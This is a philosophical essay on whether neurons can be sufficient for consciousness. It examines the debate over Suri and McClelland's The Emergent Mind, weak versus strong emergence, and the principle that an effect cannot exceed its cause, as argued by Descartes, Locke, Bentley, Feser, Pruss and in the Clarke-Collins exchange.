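# Can physical processes be sufficient for consciousness? Causes, wetness and emergence

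## The question and the terms it needs

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send signals on. Few people think a single neuron reasons or feels, yet the person does both. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether parts like these can be enough for a mind by themselves. Those who deny it often rely on an old principle, which Descartes used in the seventeenth century, that an effect cannot contain what its cause lacks. A common reply is that water is wet although no water molecule is.

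### The exchange over *The Emergent Mind*

The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri and the cognitive psychologist James McClelland take the second side in their book *The Emergent Mind* (2025). *The Science of Emergence*, their summary of the book, explains the idea with ants. If you put an obstacle across a trail, the ants soon find the shortest way round it, though no ant knows which way is shorter. Each ant lays down a scent and follows the strongest scent it meets. Ants going back and forth cover the short route more often, so the scent there builds up and draws more ants. Suri and McClelland also use the example of water, whose properties come from the way hydrogen and oxygen bond and the way the resulting molecules interact, and write that "we think it's similar with the mind". When a neuron fires, it makes the neurons connected to it more or less likely to fire, and a thought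 is a pattern of firing across many parts of the brain. Hearing a friend's name calls up his face because the cells for the sound and the face were active together when you met him, which strengthened the connections between them.

In November 2026 a series of posts, starting with Science and Culture Today's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026), previewed a public discussion between Suri and the philosopher Jay Richards at COSM, a technology conference. The writer says he will moderate the discussion, and COSM's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists the moderator as Walter Myers III, an engineering manager at Microsoft. Myers quotes the book's central proposal, that "thinking emerges from components that themselves cannot think", and its remark that no single water molecule has the property of wetness. He then asks whether the authors mean weak emergence, in which a complete account of the neurons would in principle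 be a complete account of thinking, or strong emergence, in which the mind may be more than its machinery. He thinks their examples fit weak emergence better.

The site belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and is a party to this dispute. Richards is a senior fellow there, and Mind Matters (2025), another of the institute's outlets, published a conversation with three of its people about an anthology arguing that mind and brain are distinct. These ties don't make Myers's question a bad one, and he is generous about what the authors concede.

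They concede that how neural networks produce the experience of consciousness "remains elusive", in a passage that Myers quotes in Science and Culture Today. None of their network models of perception, memory, language and reasoning required any assumption about consciousness. They do not see why the jobs that other scientists have suggested for consciousness, such as marking events as pleasant or painful, would require it. They find two possibilities equally attractive: that consciousness accompanies some brain activity but has no effects, or that it helps to guide that activity.

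Yet McClelland also says, in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines*, that signals between neurons give rise to "our experience itself". The two statements are compatible because we can know that one thing causes another without knowing how, as people long did with willow bark and pain relief. Philosophers call what is missing here the explanatory gap, meaning that no physical description seems to show why a process comes with experience. Someone who only wants the details can wait for more neuroscience, but waiting doesn't answer the objection that physical processes can't give rise to experience.

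### The objector's argument

Myers, in Science and Culture Today, puts the doubt as a question. Complexity comes in degrees, while a thing either feels something or doesn't, so how does adding more of one kind of thing produce another kind? An objector who wanted a proof of impossibility could argue like this:

1. No neuron is conscious.
2. An effect cannot have what its causes lack. (In another version: a whole cannot have what its parts lack.)
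3. So neurons cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

Suppose that neurons were sufficient for consciousness. Then nothing else would be needed, and the neurons would be its whole cause, or all of its parts. By step 2, consciousness would already have to be in them. But by step 1 it isn't, so neurons can't be sufficient.

Step 1 is about individual neurons, but if an experience has a neural cause, that cause is a great many neurons connected in a particular way and firing in a particular order. The objector therefore needs step 2 to mean that the organised network also lacks what every neuron lacks, at least until something is added. Suri responds to this assumption by arguing that sustained two-way signalling across networks is what matters. Myers, who has just pointed out that hurricanes and economies are very complex and have no minds, grants that this is a more precise claim than "sufficient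 complexity".

We will call the causal version of step 2 the containment principle. On this principle, whatever is in an effect must already be in its total cause in some way. The phrase "in some way" can be read in many ways, and so can several other words in the argument.

### Thought and experience

A creature has consciousness, or experience, if there is something it is like for that creature to be in its current state. This test comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on bats. If it is like something to be a bat, the bat is conscious. Science and Culture Today's *For Thomas Nagel, AI Consciousness Is “Just Ridiculous”* (2026) adds the opposite case of a turnip, which is not conscious because being a turnip is not like anything. Thought here covers reasoning, judging, calculating and understanding, whether or not anybody feels them happening. For example, you might give up trying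 to remember an actor's name, only for it to come to you an hour later. Presumably some search went on in the meantime without your feeling it. Experience can also occur with almost no reasoning, as in the throb of a stubbed toe.

People often conflate intelligence and consciousness. Seth distinguishes them in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he asks whether AI systems could be conscious as well as intelligent and challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness. In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin list the idea that consciousness emerges from complex matter among the assumptions AI researchers may hold without examining them.

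The distinction matters because *The Emergent Mind* makes a central proposal about thinking but calls experience elusive. It has working models of thought. A language model trained only to predict the next word can do arithmetic, though no single unit in it can, and Suri, as quoted by Science and Culture Today, calls the thinking in such models "similar to ours in some ways but not in others". If calculating counts as thought whether or not anyone feels it, this example already counts against step 2 as a claim about thought. Myers would ask whether similar output implies a similar kind of thinking. Nobody has a comparable demonstration for experience, which is the subject of the argument above.

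### Causing and constituting

A cause brings about something distinct from itself, while a thing's constituents make it up. Rain causes a puddle, and water molecules constitute it. The puddle can remain after the rain stops, but not if you take away the molecules.

Suri and McClelland use both kinds of language. In the lines Myers quotes in his first post, they call interactions between neurons "the engine of the mind", and an engine drives something other than itself. But a line later they call perceiving a face or worrying about a train "patterns of activation", which sounds as though the firing is the worrying. In KQED's radio interview *How Intelligence – Both Human and Artificial – Happens*, McClelland says that conscious experience "arises from" activity across several brain areas at once, which could mean either that the activity causes the experience or that it is the experience.

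The causal and constituting readings face different objections. If neurons cause experience, experience is separate from them, and an objector can ask where its new feature came from. If neurons constitute experience, there is nothing separate to account for, and the objector has to explain instead why unfeeling parts could never make up something that feels. The wetness comparison belongs with the constituting reading, since molecules do not first exist and then produce wetness as a separate result. It may therefore fail to answer an objector who has the causal reading in mind.

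### Two strengths of "sufficient"

A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A. Oxygen is necessary for a candle to burn in an ordinary room, but a candle can stay unlit even when oxygen is present. A is sufficient for B if B always occurs when A does. Plunging a burning candle into water is sufficient to put it out, but not necessary, since you could blow it out instead.

Suri thinks it possible that only a brain "of sufficient complexity" can consciously feel pleasure or pain. Despite the word "sufficient", this makes a complex enough brain a necessary condition for such feelings. Someone who believes in souls could agree, if they think a soul needs a complex brain to work with.

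Sufficiency comes in two strengths. A is lawfully sufficient for B if A guarantees B given the actual laws of nature. Letting go of a cup in mid-air, with nothing to hold it up, is lawfully sufficient for its falling. But this guarantee depends on gravity, and under different laws the cup could, without contradiction, stay put. A possible world, as philosophers use the term, is a complete way things could have been. A is metaphysically sufficient for B if A guarantees B in every possible world, so that nothing needs to be added to A to get B. Having exactly three coins in your pocket is metaphysically sufficient for having an odd number of coins there, whatever the laws of nature are.

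To apply this to the brain, let P be the complete physical truth about a brain and its surroundings, including the laws of physics. Let E be some experience, and let L be a further law, if there is one, that links physical states to experiences.

- Metaphysical sufficiency: P guarantees E, with nothing added.
- Lawful sufficiency: P guarantees E given all the actual laws, and these may include L.

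The first claim entails the second, but not the reverse. Take a dualist, someone who holds that minds or mental properties are something over and above the physical. She may believe in a basic law by which a nervous system in a certain state always comes with a certain experience. She would then think that, in the actual world, a working brain of the right kind is always enough for experience. But she also thinks that in a possible world without that law, the same neurons would fire and people would say the same words, and no one would feel anything. So she can sincerely say that physical processes are sufficient for consciousness. Someone who believes in souls can say it too if she thinks the laws attach a soul to every brain of the right kind, but not if she thinks God decides case by case.

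A physicalist holds that everything, including consciousness, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, and so needs the stronger claim. Many statements in this debate don't make clear which claim the speaker means. Nagel said in his 2026 interview with *Wired* that the truth more than likely links certain kinds of physical processes and systems to mental phenomena. A physicalist could accept that, and so could the dualist with her law. Suri and McClelland's remark about the jobs of consciousness is a little clearer. If those jobs could be done without consciousness, then doing them is not metaphysically sufficient for it. But Suri and McClelland say only that they don't see why the jobs couldn't be done without it, which is weaker, and a list of jobs may leave out something about the brain that matters.

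The objector also has to decide which claim to deny in step 3. The containment principle makes no exception for effects that follow by law, so if it is true, it seems to count against dualists who think neurons produce experience through a basic law, as well as against physicalists. An objector who wants to leave room for this kind of dualism could count the law as part of the total cause. Or the objector could conclude only that neurons are not metaphysically sufficient, but would then have to give up the containment principle and find another reason for that conclusion.

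### Weak and strong emergence

McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, notes that people often define an emergent property as one that a whole system has but none of its components has. That definition leaves open whether the property follows from the components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* roughly defines emergent things as arising out of more fundamental things while being novel or irreducible with respect to them, but describes each of those terms as slippery.

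In weak emergence, a whole has a property that its parts lack but that follows in principle from the parts and their arrangement. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it is heading forwards, and this follows from how drivers brake and pull away. In strong emergence, the property does not follow even in principle, and depends on a further basic law. There is no agreed everyday case, but an invented one would be piles of bricks that start to hum when they reach a thousand bricks, though nothing about bricks, air or piling accounts for it. Physicists would have to add "piles of a thousand bricks hum" to the basic laws. One objection to the idea, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, is that it may have no genuine cases.

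Definitions of emergence vary. The Internet Encyclopedia ties strong emergence to wholes that act back on their parts, as Myers does, and weak emergence to unpredictability. The definitions used here require neither. Under them, an experience with no effects would still be strongly emergent if it took its own law to produce it, which fits one of the two options that Suri and McClelland find attractive. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) sets a less demanding minimum for scientific use, which is that a system reorganises so that a shorter description, without the microscopic detail, is enough to predict it. It gives the example of engineers who build bridges without quantum mechanics. Brains may well be emergent in that sense, but this would leave the question about experience unanswered.

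Weak emergence goes with metaphysical sufficiency, and strong emergence with lawful sufficiency only. So when Myers asks which kind of emergence the authors mean, he is also asking which kind of sufficiency they mean. In 2010 McClelland tended to side with those who see consciousness as little different in character from other emergent phenomena, which suggests weak emergence. He attributed to the philosopher David Chalmers the rival view that consciousness arises in so complex a way that science will never understand it. That view is not strong emergence as defined here, because something too complex for any scientist to work out might still follow in principle from the physical facts.

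### The main positions

Most of these positions appear on the map that Myers borrows from Paul Churchland's textbook *Matter and Consciousness*. Panpsychism is an addition.

- Substance dualists, Descartes among them, hold that the mind is a non-physical thing distinct from the body.
- Property dualists hold that only matter exists but that some mental properties are not physical.
- Identity theorists are physicalists who say that mental states simply are brain states.
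- Functionalists say that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of.
- Behaviourists take talk about the mind to be talk about how people tend to behave.
- Eliminative materialists expect neuroscience to replace everyday notions such as belief and desire.
- Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter already have some form of experience.

Myers places Suri and McClelland mostly with the functionalists, with the proviso, in their words, that "the mechanisms do matter". A panpsychist could escape the objector's argument by denying step 1, that the ingredients of a brain lack experience. Suri accepts step 1, since he writes that his framework does not attribute any form of proto-consciousness to simple physical systems. For him, step 2 must therefore be false if neurons are sufficient for consciousness.

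## The claim that an effect cannot exceed its cause

### Descartes and his critics

Descartes used the containment principle to argue that God exists. In the third part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he asked what could have given him the idea of an infinite and perfect being. His answer relied on the rule that the total efficient cause of a thing, meaning everything that brings it into being or changes it, must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He reasoned that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and a cause cannot give what it doesn't have, so any extra reality in the effect would have come from nothing.

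A cause can have what is in its effect either "formally" or "eminently". It has it formally if it has the same feature, as a hot stove has the heat it gives to a pan, and eminently if it has something higher that can do the same work. Descartes needed eminent containment because he believed that God made stones, and God does not have the features of a stone. He also applied the rule to what ideas represent. The idea of God represents infinite perfection, so its cause must really have infinite perfection, which a finite mind lacks.

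Descartes showed the *Meditations* to other thinkers before publishing it and printed their criticisms with his answers. In *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, Thomas Hobbes asks whether one thing can be more of a thing than another. Descartes says it can. A substance, which exists in its own right, has more reality than a mode, which is a way that a substance is, as being round is a way that a ball is. An infinite substance would have more reality than a finite one. The ranking is coarse, and a cat and a stone have the same degree of reality because both are finite substances.

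The Dutch theologian Caterus objected that what an idea represents needs no cause, because "being thought of" is only a label we apply to a thing. Descartes replied with the example of someone who has the idea of a very intricate machine, and said we can fairly ask where the intricacy came from. Perhaps the person has seen such a machine, or knows a lot of mechanics, or is clever enough to invent it unaided. Descartes insists that the cause, whatever it was, must itself have all that intricacy, either straightforwardly or in a higher form. But before the clever inventor thinks of the machine, she has only the ability to think of it. If that counts as already having the intricacy, then a cause can contain an effect just by being able to produce it.

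The friar Marin Mersenne, who collected the second set of objections, included a counterexample. People at the time believed that sun, rain and earth produced flies, although living things are nobler than lifeless ones. Descartes answered that either flies have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or the extra perfection comes from a further cause that nobody has noticed. In 1668 the physician Francesco Redi found evidence against the example. He covered jars of meat with gauze, and no maggots appeared in the meat because flies could no longer lay their eggs there. But Descartes's answer would work just as well against any counterexample, so it is hard to see what could count against the rule. A physicalist could also use the first half of that answer, and say that experience is nothing over and above a suitably organised body.

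Another critic, Pierre Gassendi, thought the rule applied only to what a thing is made from, not to whatever makes it. A house gets its substance from stone and timber, not from the builder. Descartes replied that the form of the house could not be in the materials beforehand, so it had to be in the efficient cause, here the builder. Anyone who objects that neurons lack experience has to say whether neurons are supposed to produce experience, as a builder produces a house, or to be what experience is made from.

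### Thinking matter

Later writers, including the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth in *The True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678), used the principle to argue against the idea that matter could think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth*, he adopted Descartes's view of body as inert, extended stuff that varies only in size, shape, position and motion, and he held that such stuff could never originate movement, life or thought. He also used the atheists' maxim that nothing comes from nothing against them. He argued that if an effect is more perfect than its cause, the surplus has come from nothing, so atheists who claim that mindless atoms produce minds contradict their own maxim.

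Richard Bentley, a clergyman and classical scholar, argued by elimination in his sermon *Matter and Motion cannot think* (1692). If all matter could think, every stone would be a rational creature, and each atom of your body would be a separate animal. The brain can't think by virtue of being a special kind of matter, because many other things are also soft, white and warm. If motion were enough, a ship under sail would be intelligent. If thought required a particular kind of motion, someone should be able to explain why moving in a circle produces it and moving in a parabola doesn't. The remaining possibility was that thought arises when particles strike one another, which Bentley's opponents compared to flint and steel making fire only when they collide. He answered that the blow only breaks off some particles and sets them whirling, while the flame as we see it is in us, and that it would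 be a miracle if flint and steel were to "strike out Definitions and Syllogisms".

Bentley says that "nothing can give more than it has", but only at the end, when he argues that whatever created our souls must be intelligent. His argument against matter relies on the claim that one piece of matter can pass only motion to another. This claim combines the containment principle with a list of what matter contains, and the list was too short even in 1692. Newton had published his law of gravitation five years earlier, and gravity doesn't consist of particles colliding. Adding gravity to the list doesn't add experience, but it does show that you can't work out everything matter can do by thinking about size, shape and collisions. Bentley also admits that one motion of the body produces pleasure in the mind and another produces pain, and says that we can't understand why. So he accepts that a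 motion can help cause an experience that is nothing like it, as long as there is a soul to have the experience.

Locke gives the most careful version of the argument in Book IV, chapter 10 of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*. He wants to show that something has existed from eternity and that it thinks. If a pebble had always existed, alone in the universe, he argues, it could never start to move, so its motion would have to be eternal too or come from something else. Even if matter and motion were both eternal, the particles would only push and resist one another as larger bodies do, however finely the matter was divided and whatever shapes and motions it had. Locke thinks that expecting this to produce knowledge is like expecting a triangle to make its own angles add up to more than two right angles. He concludes that whatever came first must have had at least all the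 perfections that could ever exist afterwards, and so must have been a thinking being.

In the third chapter of the same book, however, Locke says that for all we can tell, God may have given "some systems of matter, fitly disposed" the power to think. This is consistent with the tenth chapter, where he denies that unthinking matter could give itself thought or be the first source of thought, but not that a thinking being could give matter that power. So even if Locke's principle is true, it supports a thinking first cause and leaves open whether people have immaterial souls. Bentley saw that he needed a stronger claim, and said that not even an omnipotent God could make a body that thinks. This goes well beyond the principle that nothing gives more than it has, and he defends it by saying that the ideas of matter and thought are incompatible.

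Locke also weakens his own argument. His main reason for saying that matter cannot produce thought is that we can't conceive how it would. A few pages later, he rejects the same kind of reasoning from people who deny that God could create matter out of nothing. We can't conceive how a thought moves a hand either, he says, and yet it does. He is defending the power of an infinite being there, but his example is an ordinary human hand, and it is hard to see why the same caution shouldn't apply to matter producing thought.

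### The modern version

Philosophers who follow the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas still defend the rule as the "principle of proportionate causality". Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), requires only that the effect be in its total cause "in some way". He derives this from an account of change in which something potential becomes actual, and only something actual can bring that about. Heat that is merely potential, for example, won't melt an ice cube. If a feature of an effect were in no way present in its total cause, that feature would have become actual without anything actual to bring it about.

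"Total cause" covers everything that contributes to an effect. According to the lexicon entry *Principle of Proportionate Causality*, several causes can produce an effect together, and none of them has to be as great as the effect. In *Aquinas*, Feser gives the example of a puddle of red liquid near a tap. You wouldn't think tap water alone had made it, because nothing in water accounts for the red. You would look for something else, such as rust in the pipe or a spilled drink.

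In the same passage Feser adds a third way for a cause to have what it gives. As well as formally or eminently, a cause can have it "virtually", which means having the power to produce it. The man who gave you a black eye needn't have one himself, since he has a fist and the strength to use it. Feser treats evolution similarly. Biologists explain new features by mutations, changes in the environment and natural selection, which together make up the total cause, so they do not suppose that the features arise from nowhere.

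That is a reasonable thing to say about evolution, but it shows how weak the requirement "in some way" can be. Four billion years ago there were no eyes. If chemistry, mutation and selection contained eyes "in some way", it is not obvious why a developing brain couldn't contain experience in some way too. Aquinas himself was less strict than one might expect. He did think that higher animals could come only from parents of their own kind, but according to Carl (2020), in *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species*, he based this on the biology he had inherited from Aristotle and on a further causal principle that seems compatible with evolution, not on the principle of proportionate causality.

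### Four readings and a struck match

Suppose you strike a cold match on its box and drop it into a heap of dry wood, and the wood catches fire. Whether the cause contained the fire depends on what we mean by containing. The principle could mean any of these:

- Resemblance: the cause is like the effect.
- Perfection: the cause has at least as much reality or perfection as the effect.
- Quantity: the cause has at least as much of some conserved quantity as the effect.
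- Power: the cause has the power to produce the effect.

A burning match resembles the wood it sets alight, but the match itself was lit by scraping it against a box when both were cold. If causes always had to resemble their effects, only fire could start a fire. You could answer that heat is the motion of molecules and that scraping a match is also motion. But if such a weak resemblance is enough, neurons may meet the requirement too, since their activity and our experience both change from moment to moment and both vary in intensity. A requirement strict enough to exclude neurons would also exclude the cold match as a cause of fire.

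It is hard to say whether a fire is more perfect than a match. Descartes ranks both as finite bodies, so his principle allows a match to cause a fire. It also allows a brain to cause an experience, because a brain is a finite substance, an experience is a mode, and substances have more reality than modes. Even an immaterial mind would have only as much reality as a brain, since it would be another finite substance. To show that mind and brain are different substances, Descartes had to rely on his definitions of mind and matter.

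An objector would therefore need a finer ranking, such as the one Oderberg (2021) develops in *Restoring the hierarchy of being*. In the relevant part of his definition, one kind of thing is superior to another if it has all the other's most general powers and further ones that those shared powers do not wholly explain. Animals rank above plants because they grow and feed as plants do and are also aware, and Oderberg thinks it plausible that nothing without awareness could wholly explain awareness. His definition handles awkward cases well. For example, bats do not outrank other mammals, because ordinary mammalian limbs explain how bats can fly. But you can't use the ranking to show that unconscious things are unable to explain consciousness, because you have to decide whether they can before you rank them. Oderberg is open about this, and says he is not addressing reductionists, who think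 physics and chemistry explain every feature of living things.

Only the quantity reading has support from physics. A burning wooden match releases about a thousand joules, and a kilogram of dry wood releases more than ten million. Energy is still conserved, because the match, the wood and the oxygen together contain enough of it. This principle could rule out neurons as a cause of experience only if experience were also a conserved quantity, and nothing suggests that it is. Doctors do not assume that a patient's experience is stored somewhere while she is under a general anaesthetic. Locke's pebble argument is persuasive partly because of this confusion. Physics now has conservation laws for momentum and energy that support a version of the idea that motion has to come from somewhere, but Locke treats thought in the same way without any such law for thought.

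The match had the power to light the fire, given the wood and the air, because it did light it, and the same is true of every cause. Pruss (2025) is sympathetic to the principle, but in *A Thomistic argument for the Principle of Proportional Causality* he agrees that it becomes trivial once "virtually" is on the list, a point he credits to a student, Colin Causey. If neurons produce experience, they have the power to produce it. We could use the principle to conclude that they don't produce it only if we already knew that they lack this power, which is what the two sides disagree about.

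Any reading of the principle that would exclude neurons therefore either has ordinary counterexamples or depends on a ranking that already assumes the conclusion, and the safe readings don't exclude neurons. I suspect the principle seems so obvious because people accept it in a safe sense, in which energy has to come from somewhere and a thing can do only what it has the power to do, and then apply it in a stronger one.

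### The best case for the principle

Defenders can reply that a thing's powers must depend on its other features. A match can make fire because of the chemicals in its head and on the box, and a chemist who understood them could see that a flame would follow. So "virtually" need not be an empty word, because it could mean that anyone who fully understood the cause's features could see why the effect comes about. The cold match meets this condition, and so does the fist that causes a black eye. But nobody has yet shown how understanding the firing of neurons would let someone see why there is any experience.

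Pruss supports this approach by noting that the counterexamples to the claim that an effect can't be more perfect than its cause seem to involve differences of degree. For example, two parents who are bad at mathematics can have a child who is a genius, and a robot that assembles parts at random might build a better robot. The claim is much more plausible when applied to something conscious coming from something that isn't, which looks like a difference in kind. Pruss admits that "difference in kind" is too vague, since dogs and wolves could count as different kinds, yet dogs came from wolves. He therefore tries to define it in terms of whether we can understand one thing through another.

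Say that a good G is *below or level with* a good H if you can understand G by understanding H. If each lets you understand the other, they count as the same perfection. Pruss then makes four assumptions, which he takes from or models on Aquinas:

1. If understanding Q lets you understand P, but not the other way round, then Q is the better perfection.
2. By understanding a cause, you understand its effect.
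3. To understand a thing, you need only understand the goods it has.
4. Goods that a thing can have together add up to a good.

When a cause gives its effect some good G, all the goods of the cause taken together form a good, H, by assumption 4. Anyone who understands H understands the cause, by assumption 3, and so understands G, by assumption 2. G is therefore below or level with H. If they are level, the cause has the same perfection as the effect, and so has it formally. If G is below H, the cause has a better perfection, by assumption 1, and so has G eminently. Either way, the cause contains the effect without any appeal to "virtually".

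The argument is valid, but a physicalist could accept all of it. If a network of neurons causes experience, then the network, with all its organisation, has a perfection at least as great as experience. Nothing in the argument shows that the network lacks such a perfection. To exclude neurons, a defender would have to add two claims. The first is that consciousness is what Pruss calls irreducible, meaning that you couldn't understand it by understanding any combination of lesser perfections. The second is that neurons have only lesser perfections. Pruss thinks it plausible that some perfections are irreducible, but says that this isn't obvious and that he hasn't yet thought through a version of the principle limited to them.

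We can't yet explain how physical processes could produce consciousness, which gives this claim some support, though not much by itself. Bentley's contemporaries could not have explained why a spark glows, and physicists had no good theory of the light from hot bodies until 1900. A defender would answer that a glow is a physical process and experience may not be. This is a serious reply, but it relies mostly on the explanatory gap and little on the containment principle.

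The second assumption is also open to dispute. A dualist who believes in a basic law for experience would reject it, unless the law counts as part of the cause. Galen Strawson rejects brute emergence because of a similar demand for intelligibility. Feser argues that both sides of the debate tacitly accept the principle. In his account, materialists argue that the mind can't have an immaterial aspect because evolution is a purely material process, while dualists argue that it does have one, so something besides evolution must have been involved. This is a fair reply to materialists who argue that way. But a materialist can reject immaterial minds simply for lack of evidence, and a dualist who believes in a basic law thinks that material processes do produce something immaterial.

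### Two meanings of "sufficient cause"

The phrase "sufficient cause" can mean a cause that contains enough for the effect or a cause that guarantees it, and this ambiguity makes it easy to miss where the containment principle enters an argument. Hobbes and the bishop John Bramhall used the phrase differently in their seventeenth-century dispute over free will. Hobbes used it in the second sense. He said that a sufficient cause lacks nothing needed to produce its effect, so it can't fail to produce it. If it failed, something needed must have been missing. Bramhall, using the first sense, replied that two horses may be sufficient to draw a coach, meaning strong enough, and yet not draw it because one is lame or won't pull.

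A match in a drawer has enough in it to start a fire, but it guarantees nothing. In the other direction, if the dualist's law holds, a certain brain state guarantees pain although there was no pain in the neurons beforehand. Now consider this argument:

1. A sufficient cause of experience must have enough in it to account for experience.
2. Neurons, which have no experience in them, do not have enough.
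3. So neurons are not a sufficient cause of experience.

If "sufficient" means "containing enough", the first step is true by definition, but the conclusion is only that neurons don't contain experience. Experience might still always occur when they fire in the right way. If "sufficient" means "guaranteeing", the objector gets the conclusion they want, but the first step is then the containment principle itself, which needs a defence.

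### Hume and Mill

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume sets out and rejects an argument much like Bentley's. However you divide or move a body, the argument goes, you only get bodies in new positions, and it seems absurd that motion in a circle should be mere motion while motion in an ellipse is a passion. Hume says that few people have been able to resist this argument, but that nothing is easier to refute. He argues that we never perceive any connection that forces an effect to follow from its cause. We learn what causes what only by finding that one kind of event regularly follows another, so before we have looked, anything might produce anything. We also observe that changes in the body bring changes in thought and feeling, which is the same sort of evidence we have for any other cause.

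Hume then offers his opponents a choice. They can say that one thing causes another only if we can see why the effect had to follow. In that case nothing we know of is a cause, and we could not even know that God's will moves anything. Or they can accept that regular succession is enough for causation, in which case motions in the body do cause thoughts.

Feser rejects Hume's view of causation. He argues that unless a cause is by its nature directed towards a certain effect, there is no reason why striking a match should produce a flame and not a bouquet of roses. Many philosophers agree with him that there is more to causation than regularity. But Hume's main point holds even if they are right. Someone who had never seen fire could not tell by looking at a match that it would burn. If things have powers, we still have to find out by observation which powers they have, and we can't rule out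 in advance that a brain has the power to produce conscious experience. Hume has not shown that the brain does this on its own, though. Bentley also knew that bodily changes affect the mind, and he thought they did so by acting on a soul.

Mill, in *A System of Logic*, lists the belief that causes must resemble their effects among the natural prejudices of the human mind. He sees why people hold it, since moving things set other things moving and plants grow from the seeds of similar plants. But it has often misled them. Doctors gave turmeric for jaundice because both are yellow, and prescribed the lungs of foxes for asthma because foxes have good lungs. Followers of Descartes resisted Newton's gravity because they thought only motion could produce motion. Mill says Descartes's own argument is hardly different from saying that if there is pepper in the soup, there must be pepper in the cook.

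The joke is a little unfair, since Descartes was talking about the total cause, which includes the pepper pot. Gravity is a better example. Whether bodies could set each other moving without contact was a serious scientific question, and those who ruled it out in advance because of what they thought causes must be like were wrong. Still, this counts against the resemblance reading, which someone like Pruss doesn't have to accept, since he asks only that we could understand the effect through the cause.

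Hume and Mill also give the physicalist less than she needs. Mill thinks that even if we found the motion that always comes before a sensation of colour, we would not know how or why it produces the sensation, and our explanation would always end with a separate law about colour. That makes the motion lawfully but not metaphysically sufficient for the sensation, as the dualist with her basic law would say. Mill criticises Erasmus Darwin for writing that ideas *are* motions of the fibres in the sense organs, which Mill thinks confuses a thing with its cause. But many physicalists believe something closer to Erasmus Darwin's wording, that neural activity constitutes an experience rather than causing it. A rule about causes does not apply to that claim, so the objector would need the other version of step 2, that a whole can't have what its parts lack.

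## Whether a whole can have a kind of property that its parts lack

Samuel Clarke, a chaplain to Queen Anne and a leading defender of Newton's physics, argued that a whole can't have a kind of quality that its parts lack. In 1706 the theologian Henry Dodwell claimed that the soul is naturally mortal and becomes immortal only through baptism. Clarke's published reply included a proof that the soul is immaterial. Anthony Collins, a freethinker who had befriended Locke in Locke's last years, wrote a pamphlet arguing that the proof failed. By 1708 Clarke had written four defences of it and Collins three further replies, and the exchange ran to more than 400 pages.

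### Clarke's argument

Clarke started with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) quotes. He argued that three hundred particles, each a mile from the next, obviously don't make up one conscious being. Moving them together until they touch still leaves three hundred distinct things, so he asked how any arrangement could turn them into one conscious being.

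Collins answered with a rose. Its particles together produce a sweet scent in us, though none of them could do so alone. To deal with cases like this, Clarke added a rule about what compound things can be like. Attfield (1977), in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*, reconstructs the resulting argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Every material thing can be divided, at least by God, and so has parts.
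2. The real qualities of a compound are the sum or result of qualities of the same kind in its parts.
3. So if a brain were conscious, its parts would have consciousness or something of the same kind.
4. The parts of a brain have nothing of the kind.
5. So no brain is conscious. The same reasoning applies to any other material thing, so whatever is conscious in us must be immaterial.

We will call step 2 the same-kind premise. Clarke accepts that a wall is taller than any of its bricks, because its height is the sum of the heights of the bricks and mortar. But he holds that only heights can add up to a height. If someone rejected step 4 and said that every particle is conscious, Clarke would answer that you would then be many separate consciousnesses rather than one person.

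### Three classes of quality

Clarke defended the premise by sorting qualities into three classes (quoted in Wolf 2019, *Clarke's Rejection of Superadded Gravity in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence*). Qualities in the first class really belong to the thing that has them, as size and motion belong to a stone. Those in the second are effects that a thing produces in something else. The sweetness of a rose, for example, is a sensation in the person who smells it. The third class contains "merely abstract names" for effects, such as magnetism and gravity. Clarke thought that a stone falls because God, or some other immaterial being, moves it downwards, and not because the stone has any power to fall. He took "gravity" to be our word for the regular result.

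The same-kind premise covers only the first class, so Clarke can set aside a counterexample by moving it to one of the others. The scent of the rose goes in the second class. When Collins gave the example of an eye, which can see although its parts can't, Clarke put the eye's power in the third. He said the eye sees only in the sense that a sieve "transmits corn". The eye has openings in the right places, and something else does the seeing. But he put consciousness in the first class, because a pain is not just an effect on an observer or a name for something happening elsewhere.

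Clarke answers the rose example well. If the scent is a sensation, it exists only when somebody smells it, so the example assumes a conscious being and can't show how one could arise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Collins meant the rose's power to cause the sensation, which does belong to the rose. But Clarke could reply that this power consists only of the shapes and motions of the rose's particles.

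The third class is harder to defend. According to the same encyclopedia, Clarke puts into it every quality of a material whole that its parts do not have in proportion. If so, he can't use the classes as evidence for the same-kind premise, because he used that premise to decide what goes in them.

### Collins's replies

Barham and Keck's *Does Matter Think?* reprints the part of Collins's 1707 *Reply* in which he calls Clarke's case an argument from ignorance. Clarke lists the powers of matter he knows about, finds they are all like size and motion, and concludes that matter can have no others. Collins says Clarke needed to prove that there could be no others.

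Gravity counts against Clarke's list, as it did against Bentley's. Collins suggested that God had given matter a power of attraction at the beginning and then left it to act, and physicists today explain gravity without Clarke's outside agent. But a stone's weight is the sum of the weights of its grains, so gravity doesn't show that a whole can have a kind of power that its parts lack.

Collins next replies that if different particles have different powers, they may together produce a power unlike any of theirs, as the parts of a clock do. Each particle of a brain could have a power to contribute to thinking without being conscious when separated from the others, just as the separated parts of something sweet are not sweet. Sugar, for instance, consists of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, but charcoal and air don't taste sweet. Collins adds that the new power would not be an effect without a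 cause, because the powers of the parts would cause it.

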